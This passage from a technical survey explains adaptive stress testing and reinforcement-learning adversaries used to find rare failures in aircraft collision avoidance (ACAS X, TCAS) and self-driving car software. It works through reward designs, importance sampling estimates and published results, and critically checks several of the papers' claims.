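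When pilots are not following an advisory, the adversary controls their acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. For two-aircraft encounters, the probabilities of these actions come from a statistical model that Lincoln Laboratory fitted to US radar data. Pilots always obey advisories, but they take five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors have no noise. A failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

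### Random seeds as actions

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced the method in 2015. *Adaptive stress testing* treats the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary receives:

- a constant R_E ≥ 0 if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point
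- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p is the probability density of the disturbance x in state s

This reward replaces the −∞ in the most-likely-failure reward with a finite penalty, the miss distance d. If R_E is 0 and d is in feet, a run without a near-collision loses at least 100 points at the end, because aircraft less than 100 feet apart always count as a near-collision. Such a run would score higher than a failure only if the probability density of its path were more than e^100, or about 10^43, times that of the failure's path.

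A tree search normally requires identifying the current state and returning to it later. Because the simulator's state is hidden, Lee and colleagues control its random number generator instead. The generator uses a formula to compute its numbers from a starting number, called the *seed*, which determines all of them. The adversary's action at each step is therefore a seed, which the simulator turns into a disturbance. The simulator then returns the disturbance's density, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

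Resetting the simulator and replaying the same seeds always leads to the same state. The list of seeds used so far can therefore represent the state, even though its contents are hidden.

The drawback of using seeds is that the adversary cannot directly choose a manoeuvre, such as a hard left turn. It can only draw another seed and simulate the result. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so trying one does not help predict the next. Extreme manoeuvres appear only as often as the pilot model generates them, although the search can keep building on one once it has appeared.

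### How the search grows its tree

Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and the root is the empty list. One iteration simulates a complete encounter of up to 50 steps, as follows:

1. **Selection.** The algorithm starts at the root and chooses a seed at each node it reaches. Among the seeds already tried there, it chooses the one with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)). Here s is the list of seeds so far, Q is the average score after choosing seed x, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the algorithm has chosen x there.
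2. **Progressive widening.** Before making that choice, the algorithm checks whether the node has fewer than k N(s)^α seeds. If so, it draws a new seed at random and tries it immediately.
3. **Expansion.** When the algorithm reaches a list of seeds that is not in the tree, it adds the list as a new node.
4. **Rollout.** From the new node, it draws random seeds until the encounter ends.
5. **Backup.** It adds up the rewards from each chosen seed to the end of the run and updates that seed's average: Q ← Q + (q − Q)/N, where q is the new total and N is the number of times it has chosen the seed, including this one.

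The square root term in the selection rule gives a larger bonus to seeds that the search has tried less often. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed tried four times gets a bonus of 107, and a seed tried 25 times gets 43. The search therefore prefers the first seed to the second unless the first seed's average score is more than 64 points lower.

There are so many seeds that, without progressive widening, the search would almost never try the same one twice and would learn nothing about which first moves lead to trouble. With the published settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000.

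The two-aircraft tests used 2,000 iterations, so the search tried only about 320 different disturbances for the first second of each encounter and followed each one about six times on average. Most branches were therefore only a few steps deep, and most of the later manoeuvres came from random rollouts. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring run separately because the best path often turns up during a rollout, and the tree does not record rollouts.

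In theory, this form of tree search converges to the best answer as the number of iterations approaches infinity, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the answer after 2,000 iterations.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, the latter with 1,000 iterations each. The aircraft started on course for a conflict and the adversary then picked the pilots' manoeuvres, so neither figure is a failure rate. In 75 million simulated encounters without an adversary, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.00036, compared with 0.00044 for TCAS.

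The other 82 two-aircraft searches found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues caution that, in each case, either none was reachable from the starting position or the search missed one. The 18 successes are therefore a lower bound on how many of the 100 encounters could have ended in a near-collision.

A further comparison measured how much the tree helped by running tree search and direct Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every disturbance at random, for the same computing time. Across 100 encounters, tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit increased, while direct simulation found none at any time limit. This shows that the guidance works, but direct simulation is a weak baseline for finding rare failures, and the experiment did not include another guided method such as policy search.

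Most of the two-aircraft failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning toward each other and crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay. When the pilot began the climb that ACAS X had advised, his aircraft was already below the other one and climbed toward it. Other failures happened only when a pilot manoeuvred sharply against an advisory before obeying it, or accelerated vertically toward another aircraft just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such behaviour extremely unlikely. They also thought it was rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS X could intervene sooner in these cases, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

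One three-aircraft failure exposed a problem in the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. Messages within each pair determine which aircraft goes up and which goes down. With three aircraft, these decisions can form a circle in which A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In this encounter all three received conflicting messages, so they got the same advisory and held the same vertical rate. They closed in horizontally without gaining any vertical separation and nearly collided at 38 seconds.

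The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it. The search found the problem without any information about how the coordination worked.

Lee and colleagues give this encounter a probability density of 5.8 × 10^−7 and the altitude-crossing encounter a density of 5.3 × 10^−18. The values of these densities depend on the units, so they can't be read as probabilities. Suppose that a path includes one random turn rate per second for 36 seconds. Measuring the turn rates in radians instead of degrees per second would multiply the path's density by about 10^63 without making the encounter any more likely. Changing the units can also change which failure scores highest, because it adds a constant to the score at every step and so favors either longer or shorter paths. Ranking paths by density is therefore fair only if the paths have the same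 length and the same random variables.

### Comparing two systems

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. *Differential adaptive stress testing* looks for these cases by running two simulators side by side, one with each system, and giving both the same seeds. The adversary earns R_E if the first system fails and loses d₁ if it does not. The signs are reversed for the second system, so the adversary loses R_E if that system fails and gains d₂ if it does not. The reward also includes the log densities of both paths. The tree search needs no changes because the pair of simulators still takes a seed and returns a reward.

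Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the 10 best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 had a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the two systems in the search, they found 39 paths with a near-collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

| System that failed | Paths with a near-collision | Encounters they came from |
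|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, but not TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS, but not ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Counting encounters is more informative than counting paths, because several paths from one encounter may be small variations on the same failure. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. The result agrees with the much larger random simulations, but on its own it is modest evidence that ACAS X is safer.

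Identical seeds also do not guarantee identical encounters. Once the two systems issue different advisories, the aircraft are in different situations, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Part of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots rather than the software.

ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing fast. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots earlier than ACAS X did and prevented the near-collision. In another, TCAS issued its first advisories just as the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and they had a near-collision on the third crossing.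 ACAS X gave its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

### Other software in aircraft and ships

The victim does not have to make decisions step by step. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a complete flight plan into a detailed route for the autopilot. The adversary placed up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and chose the wind at each one. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. Because each run took a lot of computation, the testers ran the software only once per flight plan and gave the adversary its whole reward at the end.

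Each method had 5,000 runs. The tree search produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method 24 and direct Monte Carlo 5. Routes sampled from a real navigation database produced none. After about 500 runs, the tree search mostly repeated earlier failures with small changes, so its total does not represent thousands of different bugs. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. The search also found a rarer kind, in which two waypoints were about 500 feet apart and the predicted turn continued some three nautical miles past its intended end.

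The reward in this study has a flaw that other testers should not copy. It multiplies the score of a failure by 100, where the score is the log density minus the miss distance, and the miss distance is negative for failures. A severe failure has a positive score, so multiplying it gives a large bonus. But a mild failure on an unlikely route can have a negative score, which the multiplier turns into a large penalty, giving the adversary a reason to avoid that failure.

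Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, used it on a neural network that keeps aircraft apart. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adapts it to ships and credits the aircraft work. In a related JuliaCon tutorial, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), observation errors mislead a collision avoidance controller. The tutorial searches for rare failures by optimizing over simulated runs, then estimates their probability.

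### Learned failure policies

A search tree is useful only for the starting position from which it grew, so testing even a nearly identical encounter requires a new search. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, therefore replace the tree with a neural network policy that can choose a disturbance in any state. Testers of self-driving cars had already made a similar change. The network needs to observe the simulation's state, so the method loses the main advantage of seeds, but it doesn't need access to the victim's internal workings.

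NASA researchers have used such policies on ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes using deep reinforcement learning to test a prototype. In slides from 2023, Lipkis and Agogino report that a failure policy caused a failure 97% of the time, where a failure meant that two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The adversary chose the drones' turns, vertical rates and forward acceleration, and the drones obeyed advisories after one second. The 97% is not comparable with the 18% for ACAS X, because the vehicles, starting positions and definition of failure were different.

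A high success rate still does not show how often failures happen without an adversary. Lipkis and Agogino estimate that probability with importance sampling, and they tested the method on a problem with a known answer. An aircraft approaches a runway while random gusts push it sideways. It makes no corrections, so its final offset is the sum of its starting offset, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten gusts with a standard deviation of 0.03 each. The combined standard deviation is

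√(0.1² + 10 × 0.03²) = 0.138

The landing fails if the offset exceeds 1 in either direction, which is 7.25 standard deviations from the centre line. The exact probability of failure is 4.023 × 10^−13, so direct simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure.

They first trained a policy for 25,000 runs with *soft actor-critic*, an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The policy learned to push the aircraft steadily toward whichever side was easier to reach. They then simulated 10 million more runs. At each step, the gust came from its natural distribution with probability 5%, and otherwise from the same distribution shifted to center on the policy's choice. The estimated failure probability is

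(1/n) Σ f(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where x_i is the sequence of gusts in run i, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the natural density of the sequence, and q is its density under the altered sampling. As in the textbook example, the ratio p/q corrects for making failures more common.

The result was 3.253 × 10^−13, or 19% below the true value. This is close for an event that happens once in trillions of runs, but the standard error was 1.378 × 10^−13, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.6 × 10^−13 to 6.0 × 10^−13, a tenfold range. Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained policies consistently gave estimates that were too low, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a system look safer than it is. The error can be detected here because the exact answer is known, which it would not be for real software.

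In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) tried to make the estimates more stable. They used *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which starts from a failure the adversary has found and repeatedly makes random changes to it. To collect more failures, it rejects any change that prevents the failure, always accepts one that makes the path more likely, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less likely. To estimate the failure probability, a related procedure samples from a series of distributions between ordinary runs and failing ones. It works with the logarithm of the probability, so its margin of error is a factor that multiplies or divides the estimate, and the range cannot extend below zero.

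The test used tree search with seeds to find the first failures of a drone whose altitude drifts at random. The method estimated a failure probability of 8.6 × 10^−12, and the exact value is 9.9 × 10^−12. One standard error corresponded to a factor of about 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average.

The same paper tests a hovering drone whose controller has a deliberate bug. The controller should stop correcting the drone's position only near the center, where |x| + |y| is small. Because of a sign error, it stops wherever |x| and |y| are nearly equal, which leaves two diagonal corridors where nothing pushes the drone back. An adversary trained with PPO for about 10,000 runs learned to steer the drone out along these corridors without access to the controller's code. Ten million runs with random disturbances produced no failures.

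## Decomposed dynamic programming and learned drivers in road traffic

A road crash usually involves two vehicles, even when many others are nearby. Dynamic programming can handle two vehicles on a coarse grid, so testers of self-driving cars can keep part of the exact calculation and approximate only the effects of the remaining traffic. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies this approach to a left turn at a junction. Its adversary produces many different failures, ideally in proportion to how often they would occur naturally, whereas the one that attacked ACAS X searched for the most likely failure.

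### A left turn across traffic

The victim is a simulated car turning left from a side road onto a two-lane road, where other cars have right of way. It sets its acceleration with the *intelligent driver model*, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, and follows extra rules for crossing the junction. Under these rules, it uses other cars' turn signals and current speeds to calculate whether there is time to cross. An adversary can exploit this by making another car speed up unexpectedly, or signal a turn and then go straight on.

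A car's state consists of its position along the lane, its speed, its lane and whether its turn signal is on. With 15 levels each for position and speed, two lanes and two signal settings, a car has 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, and a table of their values takes up about 6.5 MB. Five cars have about 6 × 10^14 joint states, and the table would take up 4,700 TB.

Every 0.18 seconds, each of the other cars receives one of seven disturbances, the most likely of which (probability 0.976) is that nothing unusual happens. The car may also speed up or slow down by an extra 1.5 metres per second squared (0.01 each) or by an extra 3 (0.001 each), switch its turn signal on or off (0.001), or change whether it is going to turn (0.001). Corso and colleagues had no driving data for these probabilities and chose them themselves, so "natural" proportions here are natural according to their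 model.

### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

Let p(x | s) be the natural probability of disturbance x in state s, and let v(s) be the probability that a run from s ends in failure. The disturbances account for all the randomness, so each one leads from s to a single next state s′. As in the vehicle example in the first section, v is 1 in a failure state, 0 in any other final state, and otherwise satisfies

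v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the disturbances. The adversary then picks disturbance x with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that x occurs in state s, given that the run will end in failure. The probabilities add up to 1 because their numerators add up to v(s).

Corso and colleagues prove that whole runs come out in the right proportions too. The probability of a run with N steps is the product of its step probabilities:

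[p(x₁ | s₀) v(s₁) / v(s₀)] × [p(x₂ | s₁) v(s₂) / v(s₁)] × … × [p(x_N | s_{N−1}) v(s_N) / v(s_{N−1})]

Each intermediate value appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel, leaving the natural probability of the run multiplied by v(s_N) / v(s₀). If the run ends safely, v(s_N) is 0 and the adversary never produces it. If it ends in failure, v(s_N) is 1, so the adversary produces it with probability equal to its natural probability divided by v(s₀), the total probability of failure, which is the run's share of all failures.

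In the Far–Near–Crash example, v(Near) = 0.20 and v(Far) = 0.03. From Far, the adversary chooses:

- Near with probability 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.03 = 2/3
- Crash with probability 0.01 × 1 / 0.03 = 1/3
- Safe with probability 0

From Near, the adversary always chooses Crash. The two crash paths have natural probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the adversary produces them in the same two-to-one ratio. An adversary that looks for the most likely failure would produce only the path through Near, and an engineer who fixed only that path would leave a third of the crashes.

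The policy is also ideal for importance sampling. Dividing a path's natural probability by its probability under the policy gives 0.02 / (2/3) = 0.03 for one path and 0.01 / (1/3) = 0.03 for the other, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. Anyone who can compute this policy already knows v and doesn't need the estimate. In practice the tester has only an approximation of v, and a better approximation reduces the number of runs needed. The approximation only has to get the relative danger of the next states right, because if every value is ten times too high, the error cancels when the adversary normalizes its choices.

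### Splitting traffic into pairs

For two cars, Corso and colleagues compute v on the grid and interpolate between grid points. For five cars, they solve four separate problems, each containing the victim and one other car. This requires four tables of 810,000 values each, instead of one table of 6 × 10^14 values.

Each table ignores the other three cars. It cannot represent, for example, a victim that waits for one car and so avoids another. To correct for this, the testers combine the four values with a fifth:

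ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + Σ w_i(s) v_i(s_i)

Here s_i is the part of the state that describes the victim and car i, and v_i is the corresponding table. A small neural network, the *attention network*, takes the full scene as input and outputs the five weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A second network, v_base, learns a failure probability from scratch and can supply an estimate where none of the pairs gives a good one. This is needed because a weighted average of the pair values cannot exceed the largest of them. If four cars each pose an independent 1% risk, the true risk is about 3.9%, but any weighted average of the four pair values is 1%.

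Both networks learn from rollouts of the full five-car simulation, in which the adversary uses the current ṽ to choose disturbances. Each visited state gets a target of 0 if the run ended safely, or the product of p/π over the remaining steps if it ended in a crash. This product corrects for the adversary's influence on the disturbances, so the targets equal the true failure probability on average. As ṽ improves, the adversary causes more crashes for the networks to learn from. The pair tables help most at the start, because they steer the adversary toward crashes before any have occurred in the rollouts.

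Splitting the states does not reduce the number of actions. Four cars with seven possible disturbances each give 7^4 = 2,401 joint disturbances per step, so Corso and colleagues allow only one car to deviate at a time. That leaves 4 × 7 = 28 options, of which 25 are distinct because "no disturbance" is the same for every car.

This restriction rules out some failures. If the four cars deviated independently at their natural rates, two or more would deviate in the same step about 0.3% of the time, and this would happen at least once in about 12% of seven-second runs. The restriction is often harmless, because a second car can change its signal 0.18 seconds later with almost the same effect, but it matters more for sustained manoeuvres. One car that accelerates by an extra 3 metres per second squared for ten steps gains 5.4 metres per second, while two cars that have to take turns over the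 same ten steps gain only 2.7 each. The adversary therefore can't find crashes in which two cars both close in quickly on the victim.

### How many failures, and how plausible

Corso and colleagues compared their method with three others. Monte Carlo draws disturbances at their natural rates, uniform importance sampling makes all of them equally likely, and the cross-entropy method fits one set of disturbance probabilities and uses it in every state.

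| Method | Two cars: failure rate | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: failure rate | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | −0.311 | 0.0011 | −0.437 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 | 0.033 | −7.374 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | −0.452 | 0.0027 | −0.436 |
| Dynamic programming (pairs and attention network for five cars) | 0.167 | −0.656 | 0.222 | −0.947 |

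Dynamic programming caused failures about 21 times as often as Monte Carlo with two cars and 200 times as often with five. The paper's conclusion reports one to two orders of magnitude more failures than the importance sampling baselines. That is right for the cross-entropy method, but dynamic programming caused failures only 3.3 times as often as uniform sampling with two cars and 6.7 times as often with five. Its main advantage over uniform sampling is that its runs are more plausible, since uniform sampling fills its runs with rare events.

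The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step, because sampling the seven disturbances uniformly gives a mean log probability of −5.27 under the natural model, almost exactly the two-car figure for uniform sampling.

An exact failure policy would sample crashes in their natural proportions, as Monte Carlo does, so it would match Monte Carlo's log-likelihood. Every run from a state where a crash is possible would also end in one. In the two-car test, 83% of the policy's runs ended safely, and its log-likelihood was lower than Monte Carlo's by 0.345 per step. Over a ten-step crash, that makes a typical failure about 30 times less likely than a typical Monte Carlo one. Some of the gap may come from the starting positions, because Monte Carlo crashes mostly from dangerous ones. The coarse grid is another likely cause. If the 15 speeds are evenly spaced from 0 to the cars' target of 29 metres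 per second, they are about 2 metres per second apart, whereas the largest disturbance changes a car's speed by 0.54 metres per second in one step. The policy finds crashes efficiently, but its sample of them is biased toward unlikely ones.

In the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) acknowledges that the size of the state space may limit this kind of sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) removes the grid and uses a neural network to output the mean and spread of a normal distribution of disturbances for each state. The method simulates runs with this distribution, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to keep a set of runs that are plausible and close to failure, and refits the network to that set.

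One test simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk over 100 steps. The reference crash probability, estimated from ten million ordinary simulations, was 5.9 × 10^−5. This estimate is based on about 590 crashes and is uncertain by about 4%. With 50,000 runs per trial, the new method's average error was 9%, compared with 28% for Monte Carlo, 22% for the cross-entropy method and 41% for an earlier method based on policy gradients. In a test with aircraft, the policy gradient method underestimated the failure probability by 91% on average and did worse than Monte Carlo, which shows that using a badly trained adversary to estimate risk can be worse than using none.

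### The crosswalk: tree search against policy search

The crosswalk problem comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018), which brought adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars. The paper compared the tree search used on ACAS X with a neural network policy trained by TRPO. The victim drives at up to 25 miles per hour and brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road, but ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. For each pedestrian, the adversary sets six numbers per step: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

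The reward is 0 for a collision. A run that ends without one receives a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. Every other step subtracts log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of standard deviations from the average to several variables. A total closer to zero is supposed to mean a more likely collision.

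| Scenario | MCTS calls, as published | MCTS calls per run | TRPO calls | MCTS reward | MCTS reward without sensor noise | TRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one pedestrian | 4.91 × 10^8 | 4.91 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^5 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2: one pedestrian, starting 2 metres farther back | 1.85 × 10^6 | 1.85 × 10^4 | 8 × 10^5 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3: two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 × 10^9 | 1.61 × 10^7 | 1 × 10^6 | −161 | −104 | −52 |

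Koren and colleagues state that TRPO needed less than 1% as many simulator calls as tree search, where each call advances the simulator by one step. This holds in scenarios 1 and 3, but in scenario 2 the figure is 43%. The published counts for tree search are averages over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the results. Without that multiplication, TRPO's advantage shrinks from about 600-fold to 6-fold in scenario 1 and from 1,600-fold to 16-fold in scenario 3. In scenario 2, TRPO used 43 times as many calls as tree search needed to find a collision. This per-run comparison somewhat favors tree search, because the tree search count stops at the first collision, before the search has settled on a path.

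Scenario 2 is easy because the pedestrian walks into the car's path without any help from the adversary. Random rollouts soon find a collision, while TRPO needs large batches of runs to train its network. Policy search is worth the extra runs when a collision requires a coordinated series of disturbances.

TRPO earned better rewards in all three scenarios, but part of its lead comes from how the two methods choose disturbances. Tree search picks random seeds, and the six normally distributed numbers drawn from a seed are almost never all close to zero. Even an ordinary draw lowers the reward by about 1.2 points per step. TRPO's network can set the sensor errors to almost zero and avoid most of this penalty. When Koren and colleagues removed the sensor noise from the tree search results, the gap in scenario 1 fell from 69 points to 9. Tree search is also at a disadvantage with two pedestrians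 because one seed determines both pedestrians' movements, so the search can't improve one without changing the other.

A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a more likely collision either. Each disturbance lowers the reward by log(1 + M), but it lowers the log density of a normal distribution by M²/2. Ten disturbances with M = 1 lower the reward by 6.9 in total, while a single disturbance with M = 10 lowers it by only 2.4. Under the pedestrian model, however, the single disturbance is e^45 times less likely, because it lowers the log density by 50 and the ten small ones lower it by 5. TRPO also ran with a discount factor of 0.99, so a deviation at the end of a 100-step run counted only 37% as much as one at the start.

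### Whose fault was the crash?

In scenarios 1 and 3, a pedestrian turns toward the car while crossing and walks into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions and note that the car's designer can't learn from them what to change. In scenario 2 they blame the car. The pedestrian walks across, and the car reacts too late because it had ignored someone who was clearly about to cross. The obvious remedy is for the software to take account of people on the pavement.

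Searching for the most likely collision filters out bizarre accidents, but it does not solve this problem, because the most likely accident can still be someone else's fault. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the victim is responsible, which would require a formal definition of responsibility for each kind of traffic situation. Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign. In the five-car crash that Corso and colleagues illustrate, an oncoming car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the victim pulls out in front of it. A definition would have to specify whether a careful driver should have waited despite the false signal.

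Whether a collision was avoidable is easier to define than who was to blame for it. *SaFeR* (2026) generates dangerous traffic with a model that has learned how people drive, and resamples the model's likely movements to favor hostile ones. The failure policy likewise multiplies plausibility by danger. *SaFeR* adds a limit, learned by reinforcement learning from recorded data, that is meant to exclude collisions no driver could avoid.

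An avoidable crash is not always the car's fault. The car could have avoided the false-signal crash by waiting, even if the other driver was at fault. For a tester, it is more serious to dismiss a crash as unavoidable when the car was to blame. Once the pedestrian in scenario 2 steps off the kerb, the car may be too close to stop, and a filter that judges avoidability from that moment would discard the crash that revealed the flaw. The filter has to start early enough to include the moment when a better driver would have slowed down.

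### Learning from weaker versions of the victim

All these adversaries need some failures, or at least near misses, to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied victims that fail too rarely for this. One was a learned driver that failed if it hit a wall in a racing simulator. Another was a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes in the median case. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would therefore have taken far longer than training the victim.

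Earlier versions of the victim failed much more often, and training had already recorded their failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then used it to predict which starting conditions would make the finished victim fail. The adversary controls only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. It draws a batch of starting conditions at random, runs the victim on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the victim fails.

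In the median case, this search found a failure of the driver after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Uesato and colleagues put the median reduction in episodes at 198-fold for the driver and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, often did well. For one humanoid it found no failures, because the victim had learned to handle those cases.

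Estimating the failure probability is harder than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover every kind of failure. If f(x) is the probability of failure from starting condition x, and p(x) is how often x occurs naturally, the estimate has the lowest variance when the tester samples x in proportion to p(x)√f(x). For example, if two starting conditions are equally common, but one always leads to failure and the other does so 1% of the time, the tester should choose the first ten times as often, not a hundred times. The square root appears because chance still affects the outcome after the tester has chosen x. In the left-turn problem, the disturbances fully determine the outcome, so f is either 0 or 1 for each complete run and the square root makes no difference.

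The guided method needed 750 episodes to estimate the driver's true failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

The method assumes that weaker versions fail in related ways. Suppose that the risk is g(x)h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition and h on the version θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the network learns about g from it 1,000 times as fast. An error in h does no harm because the adversary only compares starting conditions. But late training can also introduce a new kind of failure, which a predictor trained on earlier failures may rate as safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided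 ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests protect against common failures that the predictor misses, but not against rare ones.

Corso's thesis applies a similar idea to the repeated tests a system undergoes during development. It reuses value functions from earlier tests and combines them using learned attention weights, so each new test does not have to start from scratch.

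### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic data for reinforcement learning contains long stretches in which nothing dangerous can happen. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed those stretches from the training data. At each step, they estimated an upper limit on the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. If the limit was zero, they deleted the step and joined the steps on either side. They removed runs that had no dangerous steps.

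The deletions help because actions that cannot affect the outcome add noise to the policy gradient. Their terms average out to zero over many runs but not in any single batch, so deleting them reduces the noise without changing the average. Feng and colleagues prove this and show that the variance falls roughly in proportion to the share of steps removed.

They first trained an adversary to cause as many crashes as possible on a three-lane highway. It controlled the eight cars nearest to the victim, each of which had 33 possible actions every 0.1 seconds: 31 accelerations and two lane changes. That makes 33^8, or about 1.4 trillion, joint actions. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Dense learning removed 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the steps. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but made no progress when trained on all the data. In one learned attack, a car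 cut in ahead of the victim and made it brake. After 28 steps that the method classed as harmless, another car changed lanes into the gap and caused a crash. Dense learning removed those 28 steps and joined the dangerous ones, which linked the crash directly to the move that had set it up.

The main weakness is the danger estimate. If a trap takes several seconds to develop and its first moves look harmless over a one-second horizon, the method deletes those moves, so the adversary cannot learn them.

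For estimating crash rates, Feng and colleagues used a different adversary. Most of the traffic drives normally, and a neural network decides how likely a selected car is to make a hostile move at a given moment. The reward for a run that ends in a crash is

−(P / q_π) × (P / q_b)

where P is the run's probability in normal traffic, q_π its probability under the policy in training, and q_b its probability under the policy that generated the data. Safe runs score 0. Averaged over runs from q_b, the product without its minus sign equals the average squared contribution of a run to the importance sampling estimate under π. Raising the reward therefore lowers the variance of the estimate. The data-generating policy has to stay fixed during training. When Feng and colleagues let it change along with π, the adversary caused more and more crashes but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was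 too low.

They measured efficiency as the number of tests needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate:

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 1.9 × 10^8 | 9.1 × 10^4 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^3 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 × 10^6 | 3.8 × 10^3 | 2,370 |
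| Real car on a highway track (American Center for Mobility) | 2.5 × 10^7 | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track (Mcity) | 2.1 × 10^7 | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the victim crashed in about 1 in 6 million tests in normal traffic and 1 in 310 in trained traffic. After correction, the two estimates agreed. The normal-traffic figure comes from 234 million simulated tests with about 37 crashes, so an error much smaller than 16% would not show up in the comparison.

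In the track tests, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware shared the road with simulated cars that existed only in its sensor data. The normal-traffic figures for the tracks are calculated estimates because nobody can drive a track 25 million times, so there is no independent crash rate to compare them with. If the reported precision is right, the 156 highway tests must have included at least about 25 simulated crashes, but a sample of that size could easily miss a type of crash that the trained traffic rarely provokes. The tests varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, not the weather or other conditions.

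### Learned adversarial traffic in 2026

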